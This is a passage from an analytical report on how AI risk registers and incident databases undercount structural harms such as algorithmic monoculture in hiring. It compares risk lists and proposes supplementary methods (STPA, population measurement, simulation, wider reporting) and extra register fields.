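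The second list therefore solves part of the problem. It puts slow risks back in public view and describes their connections better than the old register did. Leaving out the scores was sensible, but leaving out the owners is harder to justify, because a department can be responsible for a risk without knowing its probability. Some chronic risks do have strong arrangements elsewhere. Climate change has legally binding targets and an independent committee that reports on progress, but these come from an Act of Parliament, not from the list. For AI, the chapter's main example of a mitigation is an institute that tests models and advises the government.

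The duty on departments also covers only acute events, so a slow harm counts only so far as it makes an emergency more likely or more serious. AI that helps criminals attack a hospital's computers would qualify. If two hundred employers shared a model that kept rejecting the same applicants, the closest match would be the statements in the chronic list that biased data can cause harm and that lost jobs could increase inequality. No emergency would follow, so no department would have to mention those applicants when it next updated its risks.

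## How much structural harm the AI lists contain

The rules for making AI lists give several reasons to expect too few structural harms in them, but only a count can show whether there are few. Rao and colleagues made the fullest comparison so far, between the risks that developers name in model cards, the risks in the MIT repository, and the events in the AI Incident Database. In model cards developers describe their own models, in the repository researchers describe AI in general, and the incident database mostly records what journalists have noticed.

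### Three lists in the same categories

The comparison covers 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, 967 from the first version of the MIT repository, and 869 incidents. The MIT team had already sorted its entries by hand into seven domains, so Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the other two lists into the same domains. GPT-4o read the domain definitions and one description at a time, then chose a single domain. It classified each description three times, and Rao and colleagues kept any answer that came up at least twice.

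The developers' shares count all 37,401 mentions, repeats included.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents | Incidents minus researchers, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety and failures | 81% | 40% | 51% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% | +5 (1 to 9) |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | +7 (4 to 10) |
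| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | −4 (−7 to −1) |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% | −5 (−7 to −3) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% | −14 (−17 to −11) |

(The researchers' 40% is what remains after the other five rows. Rao and colleagues show their own confidence intervals only in a chart, so those in the table are approximations from the rounded shares.)

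None of the intervals includes zero, but they are too narrow because they were calculated as if the 967 entries were independent. The entries came from 43 documents, and one long document can supply dozens of them.

Rao and colleagues say that researchers' concerns about governance, society and human agency account for fewer than 15% of incidents. The two domains that fit this description best, in the last two rows, add up to only 6%, or about 52 incidents. The 15% figure makes sense only if it also includes privacy and security.

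They also say that misuse and misinformation account for the largest share of incidents, which is true only when the two domains are combined (35%). Discrimination and toxicity is the largest single domain (27%), and together with system failures (24%) it accounts for about half of all incidents. Developers write about those two subjects most, so their concerns match the incident record better than the combined figure suggests.

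### How far to trust the shares

When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT entries, it chose the same domain as the MIT team 83% of the time. It agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 developers' risks. Rao and colleagues report no separate test on incidents, whose descriptions are longer and more detailed.

The disagreements followed a pattern. GPT-4o put 32 of the MIT risks under misuse, and 26 under misinformation, that the MIT team had filed elsewhere. Rao and colleagues reply that many of these labels were defensible because the domains overlap. They are right, but the comparison is still uneven, because people labelled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. If GPT-4o applied the misuse label as readily to incidents, and didn't miss as many misuse cases as it added, its labelling accounts for about three points of the five-point gap, which makes the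 finding that researchers neglect misuse fragile.

Classification errors are much less likely to explain the shortage of socioeconomic and environmental incidents. The gap of 14 percentage points is about 122 incidents. An error rate of 17% would mean about 148 mistakes, and to account for the gap, more than four-fifths of them would have to be socioeconomic or environmental incidents that GPT-4o had put in other categories.

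Other counts of the same database are also low. In the AI Incident Database's own software-generated labels, the five largest domains hold 948 of 988 incidents, which leaves at most 40 for the last two rows of the table. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025. This agreement suggests that the low figure isn't specific to one classifier. But all three counts start from the same records, so they can't show that the database is representative.

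"Socioeconomic and environmental" also doesn't mean "structural". If an illustrator accuses a single company of copying her style, the harm may well count as socioeconomic. The Uber crash would presumably count as a system failure, however much competitive pressure the engineers were under, and a flash crash probably would too. So the 4% measures how often one type of harm gets into the database, and incidents with structural causes could be much more common.

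### Four explanations for the low count

Rao and colleagues call the researchers' emphasis "forward-looking". They cite earlier work on the same database to argue that systemic harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news. This argument combines two explanations that have different implications, and there are at least two more.

Structural harms may be rarer than other harms. The share of a literature that discusses a risk doesn't predict how often the risk will occur, and researchers have good reasons to write about dangers that are unlikely but enormous. Structural harms would still matter if they were rare. If AI pushed down wages across a whole occupation, that single harm could affect a million people.

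Another possible explanation is that the structural harms haven't happened yet. The MIT repository includes future risks, which the incident database can't record. This must be part of the answer, since no AI arms race has yet ended in a war between great powers. But it can't be all of it, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes effects on labour markets and information ecosystems in its account of the real-world harm that general-purpose AI is already causing.

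A third possibility is that the harms happen and nobody reports them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel with five filters:

1. The harm is detectable.
2. Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.

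Sudden, dramatic harm to a vocal, English-speaking individual is likely to reach the lists, but slow, diffuse or systemic harm usually isn't. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern.

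Researchers who work with incident data tend to agree. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* says its count of incidents involving children probably misses those who slowly become dependent on a chatbot, because this rarely produces a reportable event. It also notes that every record comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

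The fourth explanation is that the definition of an incident excludes these harms even when somebody reports them. Under the incident database's rules, a study that finds a pattern without identifiable cases counts as an issue rather than an incident, so it would not have been among the 869.

All four are probably true of some harms, and the mixture may differ from one harm to the next. Environmental damage is a useful case. On another page of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository says that only one incident has scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. Data centres use electricity and water every day, so it would be odd to say that this harm hasn't started, and the press writes about it constantly. That leaves the definition. Using electricity isn't an event, and a score for *direct* damage excludes what comes out of the power station's chimney. (One could also argue that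 AI's share of the damage really is negligible, but then it would be strange for 38% of MIT's source documents to raise it.)

Model cards contain even less on these subjects than the incident database, even though no editor applied an event test to them and no journalist had to take an interest. Each kind of socioeconomic harm that Rao and colleagues compare, such as concentrated power or rising inequality, makes up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the risks developers report. Between October 2022 and July 2024, the share of those risks involving misuse rose fourfold and the share involving privacy and security rose sixfold, while the socioeconomic share hardly changed. Developers probably write little about these harms because a model card describes one model, which gives its author little reason to discuss the market in which the model will compete.

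### What data would separate them

A count of incidents can't distinguish between these explanations, because it depends on both how many harms happened and what fraction of them reached the database, and both numbers are unknown. The database would contain the same 35 or so socioeconomic incidents if 50 such harms had happened and it had caught 70% of them, or if 3,500 had happened and it had caught 1%.

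Suppose the researchers' 18% were the true share of socioeconomic harms. The odds that a harm is socioeconomic would be 18 to 82, or about 0.22, while the odds in the database are 4 to 96, or about 0.04. A socioeconomic harm would then be about a fifth as likely as any other to be recorded. A small disadvantage at each of the five filters would be enough to produce a bias this large. If socioeconomic harms got through each filter 72% as often as other harms, they would get through all five about 19% as often (0.72 to the fifth power). So the filters could plausibly account for the whole gap. The data are equally consistent with a true share of 4% and filters that let all harms through at the same rate.

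Comparing two AI databases can give an estimate of how many structural harms there are, but the estimate is likely to be too low. The method comes from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one database contained 60 structural harms, another contained 50, and 30 were in both, the second would contain half of the first one's harms. If it also contained half of all structural harms, the total would be 100. This method assumes that the two catches are independent and that every fish can be caught. The main AI databases all draw largely on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, so they tend to include the same harms, and this overlap lowers the estimate. The estimate also misses harms that never reach such reports.

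To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need data from outside the databases.

| Explanation | Data that would test it | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Structural harms are rarer | Audits of a random sample of AI systems in use, whether or not anybody has complained | Few structural harms in the sample |
| They haven't happened yet | The same audits repeated over several years, and forecasts with dates | Few now, more later |
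| Nobody reports them | Complaints, court files and academic studies, checked against news coverage | Many harms that no journalist covered |
| The definition excludes them | Editors' decisions on every submission, including rejections and issues | Many reports of structural harm, few of which become incidents |

The last row would be the easiest to fill, since the editors already have the submissions. The first would take much more work, and it would still miss harms that arise between systems unless the auditors looked at several deployments together. Expert opinion could help with the second. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. If experts in such a study also estimated when harms would occur, the results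 could show whether they think structural harms will come later than other harms. But experts read the same news as everyone else, so their ratings aren't fully independent of the databases.

### Lists built for large-scale risk

Some lists are meant to cover harm to whole societies. Risto Uuk and colleagues compiled *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* by searching academic databases for terms such as "structural risk" and "societal harm". The search found 1,781 documents. After removing duplicates, three researchers each screened the remaining 1,452 and ended up with 86. From these they identified 13 categories and 50 sources of systemic risk.

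The sources include much of what other lists lack. "Algorithmic monoculture", "dangerous development races", "combination failures" and the difficulty of perceiving slow harm each have their own row. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks usually build up over time, like climate change, rather than arriving suddenly. Compilers who look for structural risks can therefore easily find them and put them in a table.

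The taxonomy has limits as evidence. It rests on a rapid review of 86 documents, many of them not peer-reviewed, and Uuk and colleagues took no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. They don't say how many documents fall into each category, so readers can't tell whether two of them discuss the concentration of power or 80. They also follow the EU AI Act in using "systemic" to mean large in scale, which isn't the same as structural. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen is a systemic risk in this sense, but he is also the kind of lone wrongdoer that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought analysts focused on too much.

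### When a list carries duties

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example of such a list that companies have to act on. It dates from July 2025 and is still current. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Most of the 21 companies that have signed the whole code therefore probably have no duties under that chapter. The chairs who led the drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

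*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires those providers to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and accidents. They must also use a set of examples to list other risks their model might pose, and decide which are systemic. The table compares both sets of risks with the 13 categories from Uuk and colleagues.

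| Category in the taxonomy | Among the four specified risks? | Among the wider examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Not by name |
| Warfare (CBRN weapons) | Yes | Not by name |
| Security | In part: cyber-attacks, but not arms races | In part: critical infrastructure |
| Democracy | In part, under manipulation | Yes |
| Information | In part, under manipulation | Yes |
| Fundamental rights | In part, under manipulation | Yes |
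| Discrimination | Barely: manipulation that exploits protected characteristics | Yes |
| Economy | No | Yes |
| Environment | No | Yes |
| Power | No | Yes |
| Harms to non-humans | No | Yes |
| Governance | No | No |
| Irreversible change | No | No, though irreversibility counts towards calling a risk systemic |

Six of the 13 categories have no counterpart among the specified risks, and most of the six are structural. The other seven mainly cover harms caused by an attacker or a misbehaving model. Manipulation is the exception because it covers the distortion of beliefs across large populations, which can be as diffuse as any harm on the list.

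*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give other groups of risks equal weight. It describes the four risks that remained as largely traditional AI safety concerns and notes that they hardly cover fundamental rights.

There is a reasonable case for the shorter list. A provider can test before release whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, but no test of one model will show whether three companies are coming to dominate an economy. The AI Act also limits what the drafters can include, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a company's market share arguably isn't a capability.

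The wider examples could still bring in structural harms, since they include economic security, the environment and the concentration of power. If a provider decides that one of these is a systemic risk, it must write scenarios for it and analyse it just as it would a cyber-attack. Some of the criteria that favour calling a risk systemic suit structural harms, such as whether it grows with the number of users or sets off other risks, but others don't, such as whether it strikes quickly or a few actors or events can trigger it. The provider also makes the decision itself, and it has little incentive to conclude that its own success threatens the economy.

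Official documents in general have a similar gap. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate how fully about 1,000 governance documents, most of them US government proposals, cover each type of risk. Multi-agent risks, concentrated power, environmental harm and the devaluation of human work were among the five least covered. Governance failures were among the most covered, but the MIT team found that the model tended to rate documents as covering them just for using the language of governance, which nearly all of these documents do. Governance documents don't need an incident to report, so an event test can't explain this gap.

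### Missing, thin or unlinked

Researchers' lists of AI risks do include harm to society, and the MIT repository is the strongest evidence against the charge that they leave it out. In the 2025 version, socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in 76% of the source documents, more than any other domain, including system failures (75%) and misuse (71%). They also make up 19% of the entries, second only to system failures. Slattery and colleagues excluded papers about AI's broad consequences, which should have lowered both figures.

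The 76% figure is still generous, because a document counts if it mentions any of the domain's six subdomains. A line about carbon emissions counts as much as a chapter on inequality. None of the six appears in more than 41% of the documents, and competitive dynamics, arguably the most structural of them, appears in about half that share.

Whether structural harms are absent, thinly covered or cut off from related risks depends on the list.

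| List | No entry | Too little coverage | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | No | For competitive dynamics and multi-agent risks | Yes |
| Taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues | No | Unknown, without counts | Largely: risks and sources are in separate tables |
| AI Incident Database | For patterns without identifiable cases | Probably, at 4% to 6% of incidents | Partly |
| Developers' model cards | Rarely | Yes, under 3% of mentions | Yes |
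| The code's four specified risks | For six of 13 categories | For five more | Partly: providers consider chain reactions |

Structural harms are most often missing altogether from the incident database, where an entry requires proof that an event took place, and from the code's specified risks, where an entry requires somebody to act on it. The research lists have neither requirement and include almost all of these harms, but they don't link related entries. A company that sells AI to two hundred employers could find "algorithmic monoculture" among the taxonomy's 50 sources and "discrimination" and "economy" among its 13 risks, but it would have to work out for itself that the first can lead to the other two.

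## Methods that can supplement a list

A register describes risks one row at a time. To understand a structural harm, people also need to know how the parties affect one another, how many people the harm reaches in total, and how it might develop. Four methods can help answer these questions, and an organisation can use any of them alongside a register.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Properties it suits |
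|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis of a whole system | A diagram of who controls what, and what each party finds out | Ways that control can fail, and requirements to prevent them | Emergent, multi-actor |
| Population measurement | Surveys, linked records or indicators | A total, a rate or a trend | Diffuse, gradual |
| Scenarios and simulation | Actors, rules of behaviour and a starting point | Possible paths and tipping points | Emergent, multi-actor, gradual |
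| Wider reporting | Accounts from people whom the usual sources miss | More records and earlier warnings | Diffuse, if those affected notice |

### Analysing the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) summarises it as a hierarchy in which regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the machine. Each level sends instructions down and receives information back. Accidents happen when nobody enforces a necessary limit, or when the information is missing, wrong or late.

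System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to look for dangers in advance. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) compares it with an older technique, failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail. For the shared hiring model, the older technique would probably produce the row employers already have, "screening tool rejects qualified applicants". STPA can also find dangers that arise when nothing has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that every AI in a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

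*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the method into four stages. In the first, the analyst names the losses that people want to prevent, which needn't be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of a municipality whose algorithm wrongly denies people benefits. In the hiring example, the loss is that qualified people can't find work in their industry. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are conditions that would lead to the loss in bad enough circumstances. One hazard is that a single model screens almost every application, so a person it wrongly rejects has no other way into the industry. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that every qualified applicant must have some route to a job that doesn't depend on that model.

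The second stage is a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. The vendor updates the model, each employer decides how to use its scores, and a regulator can investigate both. Employers learn how well their new staff perform but nothing more about the people they rejected, and the vendor hears from employers but not applicants. Nobody learns how many people were rejected by every employer. A missing arrow in the diagram makes this gap obvious, but it would not show up in two hundred separate registers.

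In the third stage, the analyst asks how each action a controller can perform could become unsafe. One such action might be an employer asking a staff member to review the model's rejections.

| What could go wrong | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The employer accepts every rejection without review |
| The action itself leads to the hazard | Reviewers see the model's score first and nearly always agree with it |
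| It comes too late or in the wrong order | Staff review rejections after filling the job |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The employer drops reviews when the model's error rate improves |

The fourth stage explains why these things might happen. An employer might drop its reviews because it assumes that rejected applicants can find work elsewhere, which was true when other employers used different methods. The analysis could conclude that the vendor must report how many applicants all its customers reject, and that somebody must have the authority to act on the figure.

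In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to AI coding agents inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In those documents, they found nobody responsible for several important tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk, and nobody who could cut back a model's deployment, although someone could expand it. The companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. One of the related methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into a danger without any particular failure, so it is better suited to gradual harm.

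The best evidence that STPA is worth the effort comes from outside AI safety. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that would probably have caused at least four fewer major incidents if caught at the design stage. The pilot took little staff time, but the estimate of avoided incidents was made in hindsight, about a system that Google controlled. The AI studies show that the method produces findings, but they don't show that anyone has reduced harm by acting on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of system safety engineering on the most advanced AI as still comparatively limited.

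Practitioners also report drawbacks. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, notes that the method is unfamiliar, can be time-consuming, and identifies hazards without assessing their risk, so a company still has to decide which to deal with first. The paperwork is heavy enough that *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes having language models do some of it. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reviews comparisons of STPA with other techniques, and several of those comparisons recommend using STPA together with the other techniques.

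A more serious problem is that the results depend on the analyst's picture of the system. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards, but reply that the method at least lets other people check these judgements. For structural harms, the most important judgement is where to draw the boundary. Carlucci and colleagues drew it around the AI company, and the radiotherapy team drew it around one hospital department, leaving out vendors and regulators. An employer that drew the boundary around itself would get a thorough analysis of its own hiring, but the analysis would leave out the other 199 employers. Barrett and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't yet fully cover systems without a single controller, which include most markets.

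An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that policymakers start with a particular harm and map all the people, organisations and technology that contribute to it. The essay gives Hurricane Katrina as an example of a narrower response. After the storm, the United States spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, although weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. A regulator could draw such a map for hiring, though a single employer probably couldn't.

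### Measuring whole populations

Comparing large numbers of people can detect harm from AI that nobody could see in a single case. Researchers can estimate how many deaths air pollution causes in this way, even though doctors can rarely tell whether it killed a particular patient. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues applied this approach to AI when they followed applicants across 156 employers.

That study needed a vendor's cooperation. A survey would be easier to arrange, though less precise. If every employer in an industry rejected the same 2% of qualified applicants, a random survey of 5,000 qualified applicants should find about 100 of them, even if none knew that a model was responsible. The researchers would still need an independent way to decide who was qualified.

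They would also need to choose the right indicator. If the number of jobs is fixed, the unemployment rate may not change. A better indicator would be the share of applicants whom every employer rejects, and how many of them are still rejected everywhere a year later.

The main weakness of population measurement is that it is poor at identifying causes. Suppose the share of qualified applicants who find no job within a year rises from 3% to 6% in an industry that has adopted the shared model, and from 3% to 5% over the same period in a similar industry that hasn't. Someone who compared only the first industry before and after adoption would attribute all three percentage points to the model. The rise in the second industry suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused two of those points.

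Even the remaining point is attributable to the model only if the two industries would otherwise have changed in the same way. The comparison also gets harder as a harm becomes more structural, because if every industry adopts the model at about the same time, no unaffected group is left for comparison. Researchers have the best chance of measuring the effect while adoption is still uneven, so data collection has to start before there is much evidence of harm.

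Kilian proposes a broader measure, a "structural risk index" similar to the indices that companies use to judge political risk in different countries. It has four parts:

- diffusion: how fast AI is advancing and spreading;
- integration: how far businesses and armed forces have adopted it;
- policy: whether governments and companies are adopting safeguards or abandoning them;
- dependence: how much individuals and organisations rely on it.

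Each part of the index contains two variables. Analysts would convert them to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and combine them into a score for a country, an organisation or the world. Much of the data already exists, so the index would be fairly cheap to produce.

Kilian acknowledges that the index would track the forces behind structural risk rather than measure any particular risk. A country's score could rise because its hospitals had adopted useful software. The total could also hide a large change. If all eight variables counted equally, a 40-point jump in individuals' dependence on AI would raise the score by only five points. Some variables would rely partly on press reports, as incident databases do. The separate variables would probably be more useful than the total, especially if analysts added a few that measure harm directly. Kilian suggests data sources but gives no scores,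 so the index has no track record yet.

### Scenarios and simulations

Kilian's second proposal is to simulate how structural risks develop. In an agent-based model, a researcher creates simulated people, companies or governments, gives them rules of behaviour, and runs the model hundreds or thousands of times. Kilian suggests using values from the index as a starting point. Officials, companies or armed forces could then play through the scenarios in wargames to test their decisions.

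A very small version for the hiring example needs only one rule. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from the same 100,000 qualified people. Each employer has its own screening method, which wrongly rejects 6% of them, and the methods make unrelated mistakes. A vendor offers a model that wrongly rejects only 5%. The rule is that each year, one employer notices the lower error rate and switches to the model.

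| Employers using the vendor's model | Wrongful rejections | People shut out by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | Practically none |
| 5 | 55,000 | Practically none |
| 8 | 52,000 | About 18 |
| 9 | 51,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Every switch improves the employer's own results and reduces the total number of mistakes. For nine years, almost nobody is shut out. When the last employer switches, the number of people shut out rises from 300 to 5,000, although that employer does only what the others did. A register reviewed every year would have shown steady improvement throughout. Simulation is good at producing results like this, in which adoption is gradual but most of the harm arrives at once.

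The result depends on the rule, however. Employers might notice that the vendor's model overlooks good candidates whom they could hire with little competition. If one employer kept its own method for that reason, the process would stop at 300 people. Both rules are plausible, and the simulation can't show which is closer to how employers behave. Kilian warns that too many agents and too much complexity make a model less useful and can introduce errors, and recommends aiming for general principles rather than a perfect copy of reality.

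Scenarios are also hard to prove wrong. If a predicted AI arms race doesn't lead to war, the author can say that war was only one possibility or that it hasn't happened yet. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a model on the past before using it to explore the future. A simulation of automated traders, for example, should reproduce something like the 2010 flash crash. Researchers can also state in advance what they expect to observe. The simple hiring model predicts that employers will keep switching as the vendor's share grows, and anyone with yearly market data could check this.

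There is little direct evidence that such exercises reduce risks from AI. Kilian notes that few researchers have used simulation to study AI risk and governance. A good scenario also isn't enough to change official planning. Britain simulated a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice in 2016, but its planning continued to concentrate on influenza.

### Asking more people, and asking better questions

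Lists could also include more structural harm if more people reported it and the forms asked about it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposal for a standard form. The form has 29 criteria, narrowed down from 88 possible questions collected from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. Only seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

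Several of the questions would help with structural harms. These are the most relevant, with likely answers for the hiring example.

| Question | Likely answer | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| How is the AI system related to the incident? | It is a contributing factor | Yes |
| How much harm was there? | The number of people affected, if anyone knows it | No |
| How widely is the system deployed? | Broadly, across a sector | No |
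| Is the incident linked to the interaction of multiple AI systems? | Probably left blank | No |

The first question improves on a form that asks for a single cause, because people can select several answers, including "contributing factor". The last question seems designed for emergent harm and would suit a flash crash, but it would probably miss the hiring harm, since two hundred copies of the same model don't interact. It would be better to ask whether other organisations use the same system. Analysts could work this out themselves if people always gave the system's name and version, but that question is optional too.

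The OECD argues that consistent records would let policymakers compare incidents and identify high-risk systems sooner. This is plausible, but a better reporting form helps only if people with the relevant information fill it in.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. Pesticides are the closest comparison to a diffuse harm from AI. They can affect farm workers and consumers far from where they were sprayed, so information about the harm is scattered. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and international bodies all help report it or share data. For AI hiring, an equivalent network might include job centres, trade unions, employers and the vendor. It would be expensive to run, and the organisations would have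 to agree on how to match their records.

Many of these industries also collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. Near misses give good warning of sudden emergent harms. For example, an operator might stop two trading algorithms that have begun to react to each other. Near misses are less useful for gradual harms, which may have no single moment when they almost happen. In the hiring example, the closest thing to a near miss would be a person rejected by 59 employers and hired by the sixtieth, who would have little reason to report it.

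People may also be afraid to report. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because a company is less likely to volunteer information to an agency that can fine it. They suggest governments may need separate systems for the two purposes.

Another option is to look for complaints that people have already made. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums on the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or worries about it. The model summarised each of these and grouped the summaries into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list. Rowe and colleagues report that these cover the risks experts had already identified, as well as some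 that expert lists tend to overlook. Growing concerns included employers introducing AI before it was ready and people's grief when a company shut down their AI companion.

These are useful additions to the incident databases because nobody had to sue or interest a journalist for them to be recorded. The method is also fast, and other researchers can apply it to other sources. But it has trouble with volume and noise. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 35 were about AI harm, a precision of 70%. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about AI harm, although later steps should remove some of them.

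The filter's reported recall, the share of relevant posts that it finds, is 97%, but this figure is probably too high for the full collection. It comes from a sample in which half the posts were accepted ones, whereas the filter rejected roughly nine posts in ten. It wrongly rejected one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample. If it did the same with one in 50 of the five million or so that it rejected overall, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall was closer to 80%. (That estimate depends on a single post, so the true figure could be quite different.)

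The data can't show how common each harm is, either. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They also chose the forums that discussed AI harm most in May and June 2026, the end of the period, which could exaggerate how much discussion had grown since 2025.

The filter can also miss structural harms because it excludes posts that don't explicitly mention an AI tool. It would not count a post saying "I've applied for sixty jobs and heard nothing" from someone who didn't know that a model was involved. Social media can therefore reveal a diffuse harm if people recognise that AI is involved, but it is much less likely to reveal an emergent harm that they can't see.

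More reports also create more work, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts burden the staff who have to check them. Human reports are still clearly worth having, since people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues mention. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding which incidents countries should deal with together. Without such criteria, countries could easily prioritize an urgent harm with a single strong signal over a slow one with many weak signals.

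### Why it is still worth keeping a list

None of these methods makes lists unnecessary, and several depend on them. STPA starts with a list of losses. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* uses public algorithm registers, in which public bodies disclose the algorithms they use, to help people map the systems around them. Rowe and colleagues started without a list but produced one, then compared it with others to find what was new.

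Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three incident databases and classified how organisations and others had responded to the incidents. They started with an existing MIT classification of ways to reduce AI risks and added four categories, one of which covers denial and avoidance. More than three-quarters of the entries they could classify included at least one of the added types of response. They could find this gap in the MIT classification only because other people had maintained the three databases, and because lists provide a shared vocabulary for comparison.

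Lists also help teams remember risks they might overlook. A team that draws a detailed diagram of its hiring system may spend weeks on feedback between employers and vendors and never think about privacy, which it would notice in a quick look through a risk repository. Lists also give auditors something to check. Ziosi and colleagues note that formal risk management helps organisations comply with regulations, rank their priorities and track whether they have done what they promised. An auditor can ask why a risk has had no update for a year, but it is harder to ask that about a workshop or a simulation.

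### A modest change to the entry

An organisation could get some of the benefits of these methods by adding four fields to its register. The entry below, whose details are invented, illustrates how one of the two hundred employers might complete them.

| Field | The shared hiring model |
|---|---|
| Description | The screening model rejects qualified applicants, many of whom other employers using it also reject |
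| Likelihood and impact | Certain; the model wrongly rejects about 5% of qualified applicants to this employer |
| Owner | Head of recruitment, for this employer's use of the model |
| Response | Reassess a random tenth of rejected applications by another method; ask the vendor each year for updated figures |
| **Shared dependencies** (new) | The vendor's screening model, version 4; about 200 employers use it |
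| **Contributing actors** (new) | The vendor designs and updates the model; this employer and the others rely on it as their main screening method |
| **Population affected** (new) | Qualified applicants across the industry; the vendor estimates that every customer they apply to rejects about 2% of them; nobody has checked this figure |
| **Links to other entries** (new) | Made worse by "dependence on one software supplier"; contributes to "shortage of skilled staff"; same model as "screening for internal promotion" |

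The owner is responsible only for what the employer can control, so a recruitment manager isn't expected to fix the whole industry. The other fields record the part of the harm outside that person's authority. Where an answer is unknown, staff should write "unknown", with the date and the name of whoever they asked. A regulator that found "unknown" in the population field of two hundred registers would learn that this information is widely missing.

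The new fields could also change which responses seem worthwhile, because a measure that looks almost pointless in a single register can become effective when the other contributors adopt it. If only this employer reassesses a tenth of its rejections, someone whom the model always rejects has a 10% chance of a second look there and none anywhere else. If ten employers do the same, someone who applies to all of them has about a 65% chance of at least one second look. After sixty applications to such employers, the chance is over 99%.

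The link field is a simple version of the relationships stored in a risk ontology and the arrows in the UK's analysis of chronic risks. Each link should include a verb, such as "contributes to", because a bare cross-reference doesn't show how two risks are connected. Staff should record only the few links that would affect a decision.

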